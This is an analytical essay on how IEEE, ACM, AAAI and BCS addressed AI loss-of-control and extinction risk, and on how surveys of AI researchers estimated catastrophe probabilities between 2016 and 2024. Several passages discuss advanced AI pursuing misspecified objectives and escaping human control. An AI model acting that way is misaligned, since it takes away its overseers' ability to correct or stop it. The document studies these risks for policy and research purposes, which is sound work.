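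A second version followed in December 2017 and kept the section. IEEE stated in the executive summary that the recommendations were "the informed opinions of Committee members" and did not represent its position. IEEE's *EADv2 Feedback* collects the public's comments on this version.

IEEE published the finished book, *Ethically Aligned Design*, First Edition, in 2019. None of its eleven chapters covered AGI. According to the acknowledgements, the book left out three committees' chapters "for timing reasons": one on AGI and superintelligence, one on autonomous weapons, and one on extended reality, which includes virtual reality. IEEE still had to review and accept these chapters before publication.

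IEEE's official explanation is plausible because the chapter on virtual reality was also dropped, and IEEE had little reason to suppress that. The cuts need not reflect embarrassment about superintelligence. Still, the edition that IEEE offered to engineers and policymakers as a reference covered loss of control in less detail than the draft did. It listed harm to privacy, discrimination, loss of skills, economic damage and threats to critical infrastructure, and added only "possible negative long-term effects on societal well-being".

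IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* treated control as a matter of law and engineering. It called on governments and industry to identify decisions that people should never delegate to machines, and to adopt rules that keep those decisions under effective human control. By the second version, the project had also inspired work on a technical standard for the fail-safe design of autonomous systems. An engineer could support both measures without having an opinion about superintelligence.

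### ACM's rules for algorithms

ACM began with programs that help decide matters such as who gets a loan or a job. In January 2017 its US policy committee issued a statement on algorithmic transparency and accountability. The committee worried that such programs could be biased and that nobody might be able to explain their decisions. It set out seven principles, including ways for people to challenge a decision, records of where the data came from, audits and testing. It also held that an institution is responsible for the decisions of the algorithms it uses, even if it can't explain them in detail. The statement did not cover machines that act against their operators' intentions.

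The ACM Code of Ethics of 2018 calls for members to take "extraordinary care" over the risks of machine learning. If they can't reliably predict a system's future risks, they must reassess those risks often as the system changes in use, or not deploy it. The rule mentions neither AGI nor catastrophe, but it is relevant to loss of control because it applies to any system whose makers can't predict what it will do. Read literally, it is stricter than anything ACM's committees wrote about AI in 2023. ACM's governing council adopted the code, so the society itself is responsible for it.

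In 2019 ACM set up its Technology Policy Council to coordinate this work. The US and European committees then wrote a joint statement that extended the 2017 principles from seven to nine. The new list included legitimacy and competency, and minimizing harm (ACM, 2022). In January 2023 the council published a bulletin on algorithmic safety, which ACM summarizes as warning of harms "threatening opportunity, liberty, and even life itself". Most of this had little to do with ChatGPT, which was then two months old, and even unintelligent software can kill people if it fails in a car or a hospital.

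### Nineteen AAAI presidents

In April 2023, two weeks after an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful AI models, 19 current, past and incoming presidents of AAAI published their own letter, offering what they called a "balanced perspective". The letter, which AAAI hosts, opens with the benefits of AI, including its use in cancer screening and in working out the structures of hundreds of thousands of proteins. It then lists the signers' concerns about errors, biased recommendations, threats to privacy, new tools for "bad actors", and effects on jobs.

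The letter does not mention extinction, loss of control, AGI or a pause. The signers came closest when they asked AAAI and its members to expand their work on safety and ethics, building on existing meetings that study "both the short-term and longer-term effects of AI". Readers can interpret "longer-term effects" as including extinction or as meaning changes in employment, depending on whether they fear extinction or think the idea absurd.

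They asked governments to fund research on large models, encourage good practice in risk assessment, "insightfully regulate applications" and stop criminal uses. They wanted companies to give university researchers access to their models and share information about their safety work, and they wanted the main AI conferences to include sessions on responsibility and ethics. Most of these requests would help academic AI researchers regardless of how large the risk is, which probably made it easier for 19 people to agree on them.

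Two of the signers, Dietterich and Horvitz, had explicitly called for research on loss of control in 2015. The 2023 letter does not, although AI was much more capable by then. The two had written the 2015 article by themselves, whereas the letter needed the consent of 17 other people, so the omission does not show that they had lost interest. Seven of the signers, including these two, had also sat on AAAI's 2009 panel.

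### "Catastrophic harm" in ACM's principles

ACM's policy committees used stronger language on 27 June 2023, in principles for *generative AI*, AI that produces text, images, computer code and other content. ACM SIGAI's *GenAI* (2023), a post by ACM's special interest group on AI, reproduces the introduction. The committees wrote that these systems could cause "significant or even catastrophic harm", and that existing ways of avoiding such harm "likely will not suffice".

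That last remark conflicts with the automation view, the position that familiar engineering, labour policy and regulation can handle AI's risks. However, the drafters' remedies were mostly familiar. They kept all nine principles from 2022, adapting four, and added four new ones, on limits to use, ownership, control of personal data, and "correctability". Correctability here means fixing mistakes in what a system produces, not regaining control of a system that resists correction.

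The committee also did not explain what it meant by "catastrophic". The introduction goes on to raise concerns about accuracy, disinformation, deception, ownership, bias, privacy, security and the replacement of human labour. Several of these could lead to a catastrophe, for instance through an attack on a power grid, but nothing in the introduction points to extinction. Still, the word shows that by mid-2023 an ACM committee was willing to mention very large harms from AI, which its 2017 statement had not done.

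### BCS against "AI doom"

BCS, by contrast, invited signatures on 7 June 2023 for a three-sentence open letter that began "AI is not an existential threat to humanity". Eight days earlier, leading AI researchers and company heads had signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction. The BCS signers wrote that AI would be a transformative force for good if people made the critical decisions about it correctly. They called for professional and technical standards, a code of conduct, international collaboration and "fully resourced regulation", so that "Coded in Britain" would become a mark of ethical AI.

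The letter had 1,374 signatures by 14 July, according to BCS's *The future of AI*, which prints it with a selected list of names. Even if all the signers had been BCS members, they would have made up only about 2% of its membership. Well-known signers included Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information at Oxford, and Anne-Marie Imafidon, who runs an organisation that encourages girls into science and technology. Max Bramer, who chaired BCS's specialist group on AI, also signed, as did a professor of interactive art, the journalist who headed the think tank Demos, and a civil servant at the Department for Work and Pensions. BBC's *More than 1,300 experts call AI a force for good* noted that none of the signers ran a major AI company.

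Alan Bundy is also on the list. By the summer of 2023, ChatGPT had badly weakened his argument, which relied on AI systems being narrow, but he evidently still held his conclusion.

The letter gives no reason for its first claim. In a statement BCS published with the letter, its chief executive, Rashik Parmar, said the signers believed AI "won't grow up like The Terminator" and would instead become a trusted co-pilot. The signers the BBC interviewed gave different reasons. Richard Carter, who had founded a cybersecurity company, called the idea of an existential threat "too far-fetched" because AI was nowhere near able to carry one out. Hema Purohit, who led BCS's work on digital health, said one motive for signing was the need for rules on testing and governance. Someone who shared Purohit's aim might have signed even if they thought the first claim was overconfident.

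If the benefits depend on good decisions, bad decisions could cause harm. The wording gives no reason to think that this harm would stop short of catastrophe. Carter's reason was that AI was too weak in 2023, but that is little evidence about AI in 2040.

BCS wanted governments to regulate uses of AI, not the technology itself, and Parmar wanted "licensed and ethical professionals" to build and manage AI. Licensing suits BCS, which awards professional qualifications. BCS thought a pause would fail because some countries and companies would ignore it, giving bad actors an advantage. That argument doesn't depend on whether AI is an existential risk, and many people who fear extinction accept it.

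Did BCS's position change? The letter can't answer that, because it shows BCS's view at only one moment.

### ACM's brief on large-scale risks

In the Technology Policy Council's summer 2023 bulletin on generative AI, lead authors David Leslie and Francesca Rossi wrote that the technology's rapid commercialization posed "multiple large-scale risks to individuals, society, and the planet", and called for a fast, internationally coordinated response. Leslie directed ethics research at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, and Rossi worked at IBM and was AAAI's president.

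insideBIGDATA's *What Does the Commercialization of Generative AI Mean for Society?* (2023) lists misinformation, cyberattacks and environmental damage as harms described in the brief, although the phrase sounds like a warning about human survival. Leslie told the outlet that many of these risks were familiar ones on a larger scale. The brief also argued that if a few large companies control the infrastructure that everyone else's AI depends on, the market will tend to concentrate wealth further, and that governments should consider addressing this directly.

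Leslie and Rossi wanted governments to regulate AI at every stage from design to deployment, along the whole supply chain. They also wanted controls proportionate to the risk, and legal liability for irresponsible conduct. Leslie explicitly included *foundation models*, the large general models on which companies build their products, whereas BCS and the AAAI presidents had spoken of regulating uses or applications. The difference matters for loss of control because a rule about uses takes effect when an organisation such as a hospital or bank starts using a system, but a dangerously capable model might cause harm while its developer is still testing it. Although Leslie and Rossi were concerned with other risks, their approach would give regulators a chance to act earlier.

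Peter Levine, a scholar of civic life, welcomed the brief but thought it vague. In his response, *the ACM brief on AI*, he asked which policymakers should change which laws about whose liability. He conceded that nobody could expect much more from three pages.

One strongly worded brief is also a poor guide to ACM's priorities. Of the eleven bulletins ACM had listed by mid-2024, several dealt with AI or algorithms and others with climate change, smart cities, quantum computing and election audits. None was about loss of control. For the following year, the committee that produces the series proposed covering website accessibility, "tech abuse" and software development practices (ACM, 2024). The committee had come to treat large-scale AI risk as a normal topic, but not as the most urgent one.

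### AAAI's panel puts extinction in print

AAAI (2025) published the longest of these documents, a report on the future of AI research, in March 2025. As president, Rossi chose 24 experienced researchers to work on it with her. They started in the summer of 2024 and divided the subject into 17 chapters. Stuart Russell and Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired the chapter on ethics and safety.

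Russell and Conitzer discussed extinction openly. People find it very hard to specify a machine's objective correctly, which Russell and Conitzer called the "King Midas problem" after the king who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold. They reported an argument, much like Bostrom's, that because of this a highly capable system would very likely pursue the wrong objective, and that people would be unable to stop it. They quoted Alan Turing, who said in 1951 that "we should have to expect the machines to take control."

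They also suggested why academics had avoided the subject. AI researchers had promised too much several times, and lost funding and respect when the results fell short. Before deep learning succeeded, many people in machine learning wouldn't call their work "artificial intelligence". Researchers learned not to speculate about the future, and philosophers such as Bostrom did the speculating instead. If this is right, computer scientists' silence around 2015 was partly professional caution, which makes it weaker evidence that they had considered the danger and judged it small.

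The chairs disliked the usual division between "ethics" researchers, who study present harms, and "safety" researchers, who study future ones. They wrote that AI can be unsafe today, and that it would be morally wrong to build AI with a significant chance of wiping out humanity. In response to the objection that companies talk about extinction to seem important and to distract from harm they already cause, the chairs wondered whether a company gains by telling people that its technology will end humanity. They agreed that immediate harms deserve attention.

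Many of their examples were already happening. Scammers were changing their faces on live video calls, autonomous weapons were being used in war, and researchers had shown that a system for avoiding toxic molecules would design them if somebody reversed one sign in its program. Russell and Conitzer called current methods of making AI systems do what people want "extremely brittle". They ended with open questions, including what the early warning signs of AI systems escaping human control would be.

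Seven of the 25 members of AAAI's 2009 panel also served on its 2025 panel: Dietterich, Etzioni, Horvitz, Mackworth, Selman, Peter Stone and Milind Tambe. The 2025 safety chapter does not include the reassurance about loss of control that a subgroup of the 2009 panel had wanted to give the public. This does not show that the seven had changed their minds, because Russell, who had been worried for years, co-chaired the chapter. Panel members could comment on one another's chapters, but contributing to the hardware chapter, for example, did not mean endorsing the safety chapter.

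### What AAAI's community said in the same report

The panel also surveyed AAAI's wider community, whose answers were less dramatic than the chapter. Misinformation was among the most pressing ethical challenges for 75% of respondents, privacy for 59% and responsibility for 49%. About 56% thought that researchers working on short-term and long-term concerns should coordinate more. To address safety, 74% favoured education, 72% technical research and 61% regulation.

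The 475 respondents could choose which topics to answer, so these percentages do not represent all of them. Nearly all the figures in the safety chapter are consistent with answers from about 160 people, a third of the total, who were presumably more interested in the topic than the rest.

The results on AGI attracted the most attention. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI, and 70% opposed halting research until safety mechanisms were in place. The field had no agreed definition of AGI or test for it, so respondents may have understood the term differently.

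Respondents' other answers count against reading these two numbers as a vote that AI is safe. The Decoder also reported that 82% wanted public control of any AGI that private companies develop. Van der Weij noted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* that 77% prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly. The support for public control suggests that respondents saw AGI as different from ordinary software, though some may have been more worried about the power of its owners than about the technology itself.

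People can also oppose a halt for reasons unrelated to safety. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* describes the majority as either not supporting a halt or thinking that nobody could enforce one. BCS had objected to a pause for much the same practical reason.

People who doubt that scaling will produce AGI can still worry about AI risk. Russell fears superintelligence as much as anyone on the panel, yet he criticized the "vast investments in scaling" in remarks that TechSpot reprinted. A different method might produce AGI, and nobody knows how soon somebody will find it.

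All these answers date from before March 2025, and AI has advanced quickly since then. The Decoder's summary of the report lists weaknesses in long-term planning, continuous learning, memory and causal reasoning, but agents that plan and carry out long tasks have since come into ordinary use. Anyone who took the poll to mean that progress was about to stall was wrong. This progress doesn't quite refute the 76%, though, because developers have changed their training methods as well as making models bigger, and people still disagree about what would count as AGI.

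Respondents' views on symbolic techniques, which manipulate explicit facts and rules, look worse in hindsight. Among those who answered the questions on reasoning, 62% thought at least half the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic. But the models that matched or beat human experts on PhD-level questions in 2025 were mainly neural networks.

AAAI continued the discussion in December 2025, when Rossi moderated a recorded session on AGI with Horvitz, Russell and fellow panel member Holger Hoos, according to AIhub's announcement, *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025).

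### ACM Europe on systems that escape control

On 29 October 2025, ACM's Europe Technology Policy Committee released a brief on *agentic AI*, which its seven authors defined as systems that can set or refine plans and carry out tasks "with minimal or no human oversight". They named harms such as economic displacement, misinformation and environmental damage, much as Leslie and Rossi had. But they also discussed how self-improving technologies could escape human control, according to ACM's announcement, *Influential Policy Group Proposes Fundamental Rethinking of AI Regulation in Europe* (2025). The announcement does not mention extinction.

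The paper asked European legislators to amend the EU's AI Act. It argued that regulators would have to keep overseeing an agent after approving it, because the agent keeps running, learning and adjusting its own behaviour. ACM's 2018 code had placed a similar duty on professionals, telling members to keep reassessing systems whose risks they can't predict. The paper proposed putting that duty into law.

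Gerhard Schimpf, a co-author, said that fifteen years earlier people would have taken a prediction of "AI systems with the potential to move beyond human control" for the plot of a science fiction novel, but that the technology and its risks were now real. His history is a little too simple, since AAAI's panel had studied the possibility in 2009. But sceptics such as Littman did treat it as science fiction in 2015, and ACM's 2017 statement was about unfair decisions by algorithms. Of the four societies, ACM has changed most in what its committees are willing to discuss.

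### How drafting shapes what a society can say

| Date | Document | Main risks named | Loss of control or extinction | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2016 | IEEE draft | Unintended behaviour, weapons, bias, privacy | Dangerous behaviour by AGI | Align AI with human values |
| Jan 2017 | ACM US statement | Biased or unexplained decisions | Neither | Audits, explanations, redress |
| 2018 | ACM Code of Ethics | Unpredictable machine learning | Neither by name | Reassess risks or don't deploy |
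| 2019 | IEEE First Edition | Privacy, discrimination, lost skills | AGI chapter left out | Human control of key decisions |
| Apr 2023 | AAAI presidents' letter | Errors, bias, privacy, misuse, jobs | Only "longer-term effects" | Research funds, access to models |
| June 2023 | ACM principles | Disinformation, bias, security, jobs | "Catastrophic harm", unexplained | Thirteen principles |
| July 2023 | BCS letter | None listed | Denies an existential threat | Professional standards, regulation |
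| Summer 2023 | ACM TechBrief | Misinformation, cyberattacks, concentrated power | Neither in ACM's summary | Regulate models as well as uses |
| Mar 2025 | AAAI safety chapter | Cybercrime, deepfakes, weapons | Both | Joint work on present and future risks |
| Oct 2025 | ACM Europe brief | Lost jobs, misinformation | Loss of control | Amend the EU AI Act |

The fullest discussions of loss of control came from small groups that had chosen the subject: Bourgon and Mallah's committee at IEEE, Russell and Conitzer at AAAI, and Schimpf and his six co-authors at ACM. IEEE and AAAI could publish this material because they divided their reports into chapters and attached disclaimers, so members who disagreed did not have to block it. But this also meant that nobody could quote the chapters as either society's own view.

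When many people must approve a text, they tend to remove whatever any of them strongly dislikes. The AAAI presidents' letter is a clear example. BCS wrote its letter first and then looked for people who agreed, so more than a thousand people could back a blunt claim while those who disagreed could simply not sign. The letter's bluntness is therefore little evidence of how BCS's members were divided.

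ACM's bulletins go through a committee that had eight voting members in 2024, including Moshe Vardi. According to ACM's annual report on the series, the committee works by consensus and wants readers to see ACM as an "apolitical" source. Under those conditions, members can readily agree that AI makes cyberattacks easier, because they can point to attacks, but they would have much more trouble agreeing on the chance that AI will kill everyone. None of the documents in the table gives a figure for that chance.

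The committee also described its own membership as skewed towards people who are "older, Western, academic, male, and white". Because so many people in the field are new to it, such a committee may lag behind the views of those who build the newest systems, but it may equally resist short-lived trends.

Employers are another influence. ACM's Technology Policy Council began with a chair, seven academics and representatives of Google and Intel, according to Biometric Update's *ACM launches Technology Policy Council to guide advocacy efforts*. IBM and Microsoft employed two of the AAAI presidents who signed the 2023 letter. I know of no evidence that any company softened the wording of any statement.

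## What do repeated surveys of AI researchers show?

Surveys of AI researchers provide estimates of the chance of a catastrophe, which the societies' statements lack. The longest series with consistent questions comes from AI Impacts, a research project in Berkeley, California, that studies the effects of advanced AI. Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers nearly the same questions in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The typical estimate of the chance of the worst outcome was 5% each time. The expected date of human-level AI barely changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then became 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey.

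### Who answered, and what AI Impacts asked

In May and June 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues emailed 1,634 people who had published the year before at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. They received 352 responses (21%), as reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The next survey ran from June to August 2022. It went to about 4,271 authors from the same two conferences, roughly half of the total, and 738 (17%) responded, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022).

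For its October 2023 survey, AI Impacts added four more venues, including the AAAI conference, and offered respondents $50. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported 2,778 responses from 18,459 working email addresses, a response rate of 15%. The wider invitation makes comparison with 2022 harder, but respondents who had published at NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) or ICML gave very similar answers to everyone else where the team checked. Each respondent saw only a random selection of the questions, so some results come from a few hundred people.

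AI Impacts used a demanding definition of human-level AI. *High-level machine intelligence* exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents had to consider what machines could do, whether or not anyone used them, and ignore roles such as jury service where being human is itself an advantage.

The team then asked respondents to assume that such machines "will at some point exist", and to divide 100% among five long-run results for humanity:

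- "Extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)"
- "On balance good"
- "More or less neutral"
- "On balance bad"
- "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)"

Because of that assumption, even researchers who thought such machines impossible had to estimate how they would turn out. An answer of 5% for the last outcome is therefore the chance of disaster if the machines are built, and a researcher who doubts they will be could put the overall chance much lower.

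"Extremely bad" might also include disasters short of extinction. In 2022 AI Impacts added questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One group estimated the probability of "future AI advances causing" this outcome, and a different group estimated the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause it. In 2023 a third group got the question about AI advances with the words "within the next 100 years" added.

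### The results side by side

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| "Extremely bad" outcome: median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| "Extremely bad" outcome: mean | – | 14% | 9% |
| Share giving "extremely bad" at least 10% | – | 48% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances: median (mean) | Not asked | 5% (15.7%) | 5% (16.2%) |
| The same, from inability to control AI: median (mean) | Not asked | 10% (20.5%) | 10% (19.4%) |
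| The same, from AI advances within 100 years: median (mean) | Not asked | Not asked | 5% (14.4%) |
| Share wanting society to prioritize AI safety research more | 49% | 69% | 70% |
| 50% chance that machines outperform people at every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% chance that machines could do every occupation | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The dashes appear because the 2016 paper reports only medians for that question. The paper also gives the share wanting more safety research as 48%, whereas AI Impacts later used 49%.

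The means are two or three times the medians because a few people gave very high answers. Suppose five researchers put the chance of the worst outcome at 0%, 0%, 5%, 15% and 50%. The median is the middle answer, 5%. The mean is the total divided by five, which is 14%, and most of that comes from the 50% answer. If that answer drops to 25%, the mean falls to 9% but the median is still 5%. These five answers are invented to match the medians and means for 2022 and 2023.

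"Median 5%" means that a researcher in the middle of the range of opinion gives a catastrophe a 5% chance. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) warns against reading it to mean that 5% of researchers expect a catastrophe.

The unchanged median of 5% is weak evidence that opinion stayed the same, because people favor round numbers and the median can stay put while many of them change their answers. The share of respondents who gave the worst outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023. If another three in every hundred had answered 10% instead of 5% in 2022, the median would have doubled.

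### Earlier polls and the 2019 survey

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported a poll from 2012–13 that AI Impacts used as a model. They approached four groups: attendees of a conference on the philosophy of AI, attendees of two linked conferences on AGI, members of the Greek AI association, and the hundred most-cited living authors in AI. Of the 549 people approached, 170 responded. The poll asked about machines that could match a typical person in most professions, an easier standard than AI Impacts' "every task".

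On average these respondents gave an 18% chance of an "extremely bad" result, which the questionnaire explained as "existential catastrophe". The later means of 14% and 9% are lower, but they are weak evidence that researchers became steadily less worried over the decade, because the largest group in this poll, 72 people from the AGI conferences, averaged 24%. The most-cited authors averaged 8% and the Greek researchers 6%. Those two groups are more like the researchers AI Impacts surveyed, and the later means are slightly higher than theirs. They had only 55 members between them, though, so the comparison shows little more than that mainstream researchers already gave the worst outcome a probability of several percent before *Superintelligence* came out.

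The poll's median year for a 50% chance of human-level machines was 2040, but the mean was 2081. Respondents could choose any year from 2012 to 5000, so extreme answers could pull the mean only toward later years.

Worry about machines taking over dates back to at least 1973. Müller and Bostrom cite a poll, described that year by the AI pioneer Donald Michie, of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. About half of those who answered a question on an eventual "takeover" by intelligent machines called the risk "negligible", and most of the others called it "substantial". A large minority of the field may have taken the idea seriously for fifty years.

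In 2019, between the first two AI Impacts rounds, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues contacted 2,652 authors from the 2018 NeurIPS and ICML conferences and received 524 responses (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). The median probability respondents gave to an "extremely bad" outcome was 2%, compared with 5% in those rounds. The survey introduced a looser definition of human-level AI, which required machines to beat the typical paid worker at over 90% of economically relevant tasks rather than all of them. That may explain some of the difference, although respondents who got the old definition were about as optimistic overall as those who got the new one. Since so many people choose round numbers, a fairly small change in opinion could also have moved the median from 5% to 2% and back.

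The researchers surveyed by Zhang and colleagues gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2060, using a looser definition than the 2016 survey. When Zhang and colleagues reanalysed the 2016 data with the same method, the date was 2058. An easier target should have produced an earlier date, so researchers had, if anything, become slightly more cautious about timing. Yet they had noticed rapid progress on specific abilities, and expected 13 of 18 milestones sooner than the 2016 respondents had. They gave AI an even chance of writing a *New York Times* bestseller by 2034, for example, while the 2016 respondents had said 2059.

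Zhang and colleagues also resurveyed the people who had answered in 2016 and could match 49 of them to their earlier answers. This group's forecast for when machines would beat people at every task moved from 2062 to 2076, but with so few people the change wasn't statistically significant. The result does suggest that three years of progress had not made these researchers expect human-level AI sooner.

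### Did researchers become more alarmed?

Researchers' estimates of the probability of an extremely bad outcome changed in both directions. AI Impacts reported that the share who gave such an outcome at least a 50% chance rose from 3% in 2016 to 9% in 2022. The mean estimate then fell from 14% in the 2022 survey to 9% in the 2023 survey, although ChatGPT, GPT-4 and two famous open letters about the dangers of AI came out in between.

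Mean answers to the questions that mention extinction show no such fall, differing by about one percentage point or less between the two years. However, in 2022 only 149 people answered the question about AI advances and 162 answered the one about control, so the surveys could easily have missed a real change of three or four points. The safest conclusion is that the events of that year did not cause a large rise in the estimated risk.

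Researchers' views on priority changed much more. In each round, AI Impacts gave some respondents a summary of Stuart Russell's argument about the King Midas problem, the difficulty of specifying a machine's objective correctly. It then asked them how valuable it was to work on this problem at the time.

In 2016, 63% of respondents thought such work less valuable than work on other problems in AI, and only about 8% thought it more valuable. By 2022 these shares were 40% and 27%. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives 30% and 31%. Many researchers had evidently come to think the problem deserved work now, even though the median estimate of the chance of disaster had not changed.

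Support for AI safety research in general followed a similar pattern. The share who wanted society to give it higher priority rose by 20 percentage points from 2016 to 2022 and by one point after that. Most of the rise therefore came before OpenAI released ChatGPT, about four months after the 2022 survey closed. This question is weaker evidence of worry about extinction, because AI Impacts defined safety research to include work such as making algorithms easier for people to interpret, which someone who cared only about medical software could support.

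Researchers also became less hopeful. The median chance they gave to an "extremely good" outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022 and stayed there in 2023. The median for an "on balance bad" outcome rose from 10% in 2022 to 15% in 2023.

Other answers from 2023 suggest that the profession wasn't alarmed. About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. When asked what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 38% chose faster and 35% chose slower. And 55% thought people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research.

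AI Impacts asked researchers how much concern eleven specific dangers deserved over the next thirty years. False information ranked highest, with 86% saying it deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern, followed by manipulation of public opinion at 79%. Dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses and authoritarian rulers using it to control their populations each had 73%, and worsening inequality had 71%. These answers combine how likely people think a danger is with how bad it would be, so they can't be compared directly with the 5%. Most of the highest-ranked dangers are harms that people can do to one another with AI they control.

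The earlier date for human-level AI could reasonably make someone more concerned, even if their estimated chance of disaster stays at 5%. The question about outcomes assumes that the machines arrive and sets no deadline, so a researcher can expect them sooner without changing that estimate. Suppose someone thinks such machines have a 50% chance of arriving by 2060 and a 5% chance of being disastrous if they do. Together, these imply a 2.5% chance that by 2060 the world will contain machines that lead to disaster. If the 50% date moves to 2047, the same 2.5% chance applies thirteen years earlier, which leaves less time to prevent the disaster.

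These results don't show how many individuals changed their minds. The two original conferences had about five times as many authors in 2022 as in 2016. Half of the 2023 respondents had worked in their area of AI for five years or less, and many could not have answered the 2016 survey. Russell's problem may have risen in priority partly because students entered the field when safety was already a normal research topic.

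### Why automating every job seems so much further away than automating every task

In all three rounds, AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. The 2023 forecast was 2116 (last row of the table), 69 years later than the 2047 forecast for every *task*, so 2047 alone is not a good summary of the profession's forecast.

This is very hard to make sense of. A surgeon's job consists of tasks such as examining patients, choosing a treatment and operating. If machines can do every task better than people, they can presumably do the surgeon's job too, and every other job. All occupations should therefore be automated by the time all tasks are, or at most very slightly later if combining the tasks is difficult.

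The contradiction was even larger for the near future. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reports that the median respondent gave machines a 10% chance of outperforming people at every task within 20 years. Among those asked about occupations instead, the median was 0.01%. AI Impacts assigned people to the two questions at random, so differences in the groups' underlying beliefs can't explain the gap.

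Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they suggest several possibilities. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers one at a time, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about real jobs may remind people of the parts that are hard to automate. Some may have pictured physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". Others may have estimated when employers would actually replace workers, although they were asked to consider only what is feasible. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

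The first explanation seems the most natural, because "every task" is so abstract that people easily forget what it includes. If so, the later date comes from more careful thought, though it isn't necessarily more accurate. Respondents most often named jobs in computing and mathematics, close to their own, as among the last to be automated, and AI has since advanced especially fast in both fields. Someone who thinks hard about a job may notice more of its difficulties without learning anything about how quickly machines will overcome them.

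The wording of the date question had a large effect on the answers. AI Impacts asked half the respondents for the year in which the chance of a milestone being reached would be 50%, and the other half for the chance by particular years. For the every-task question in 2023, the 50% point was 17 years away under the first wording and 34 years away under the second. The published estimate of 2047 combines the two.

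The risk estimates have a similar problem. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Yet respondents' median and mean estimates were higher for loss of control in both years. In 2022 AI Impacts thought this might be chance. With the much larger sample of 2023, chance would produce a gap in the means as wide as the one in the table less than 1% of the time. A specific story about how things go wrong probably makes the outcome easier to imagine, so it seems more likely.

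These framing effects show that few respondents had a settled number in mind before the survey. AI Impacts concedes in its methods *FAQ* that experts' predictions are "inconsistent and unreliable". Critics also object to the wording of the risk questions and question whether the people who chose to answer were representative, although the median was also 5% among respondents who had given the subject little thought.

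Changes in the forecast dates are more reliable than the dates themselves, because a bias that affects every survey equally does not alter the difference between them. Between 2022 and 2023, the dates for all tasks and for all occupations both came closer. Even the wording of the all-tasks question that produces later dates gave a wait of 34 years in 2023, compared with 37 years for the two wordings combined in 2022. The shift towards earlier dates was therefore almost certainly real. Between 2016 and 2022, the date for all tasks moved one year closer while the date for all occupations moved 26 years further away, so those surveys show no clear trend.

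The researchers' forecasts have been wrong in both directions. The 2016 respondents expected AI to have an even chance of beating professional game testers at all Atari games by late 2033, but in March 2020 DeepMind announced a program that beat the human benchmark. Even the researchers whom Zhang and colleagues had surveyed a few months earlier thought it would take until 2024. But the 2016 forecasts also implied that about four milestones would be reached by the start of 2022, and Zhang and colleagues counted only two.

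### The 2024 results

AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024 but had not published the results by mid-2026. AlexChalk (2025) asked for newer figures in an Effective Altruism Forum post, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Grace replied in July 2025 that the results should be out soon. The methods FAQ still listed them as "coming soon" in June 2026.

The October 2023 answers remain the standard baseline. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares them with answers from an audience at Harvard. Before the event, the audience's mean estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers surveyed in 2023. Much of the difference probably comes from who chose to attend, but some could reflect the more than two years of AI progress between the surveys.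 Nobody can separate the two without surveying the researchers again.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a newer project that questions the same experts repeatedly, may eventually help. In the discussion under *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, a project member promised to include "some risk questions in future waves".

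## Why do surveys of the same profession seem to disagree?

In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, so at least half gave 5% or more. The following summer, a team at University College London (UCL) asked over 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI, and only 3% named existential risk. People can quote these results to argue that the profession is alarmed or that it isn't, but the results conflict much less than they seem to, because AI Impacts asked how likely a disaster was, while the UCL team asked which problem worried researchers most.

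### The UCL survey

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) wanted to know whether the public debate about AI, which a few powerful people dominate, reflects what researchers think. They believed that most earlier surveys had asked for predictions, which hides how uncertain and varied scientists' opinions are.

The survey team began with 43,325 papers posted between January 2020 and February 2024 on arXiv, a website where researchers share papers before journals publish them. The papers came from four categories: AI in general, machine learning, computer vision and language processing. They had 165,226 authors in total. The team emailed a random sample of 99,516 of them, sent two reminders and offered no payment. The survey was in English only and was open from 20 June to 22 July 2024.

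Of the people invited, 7,595 (7.6%) started the survey and 5,318 (5.3%) finished it. The team analysed 4,260 responses (4.3%), all from people who had finished the survey and ticked a consent box. The published response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started.

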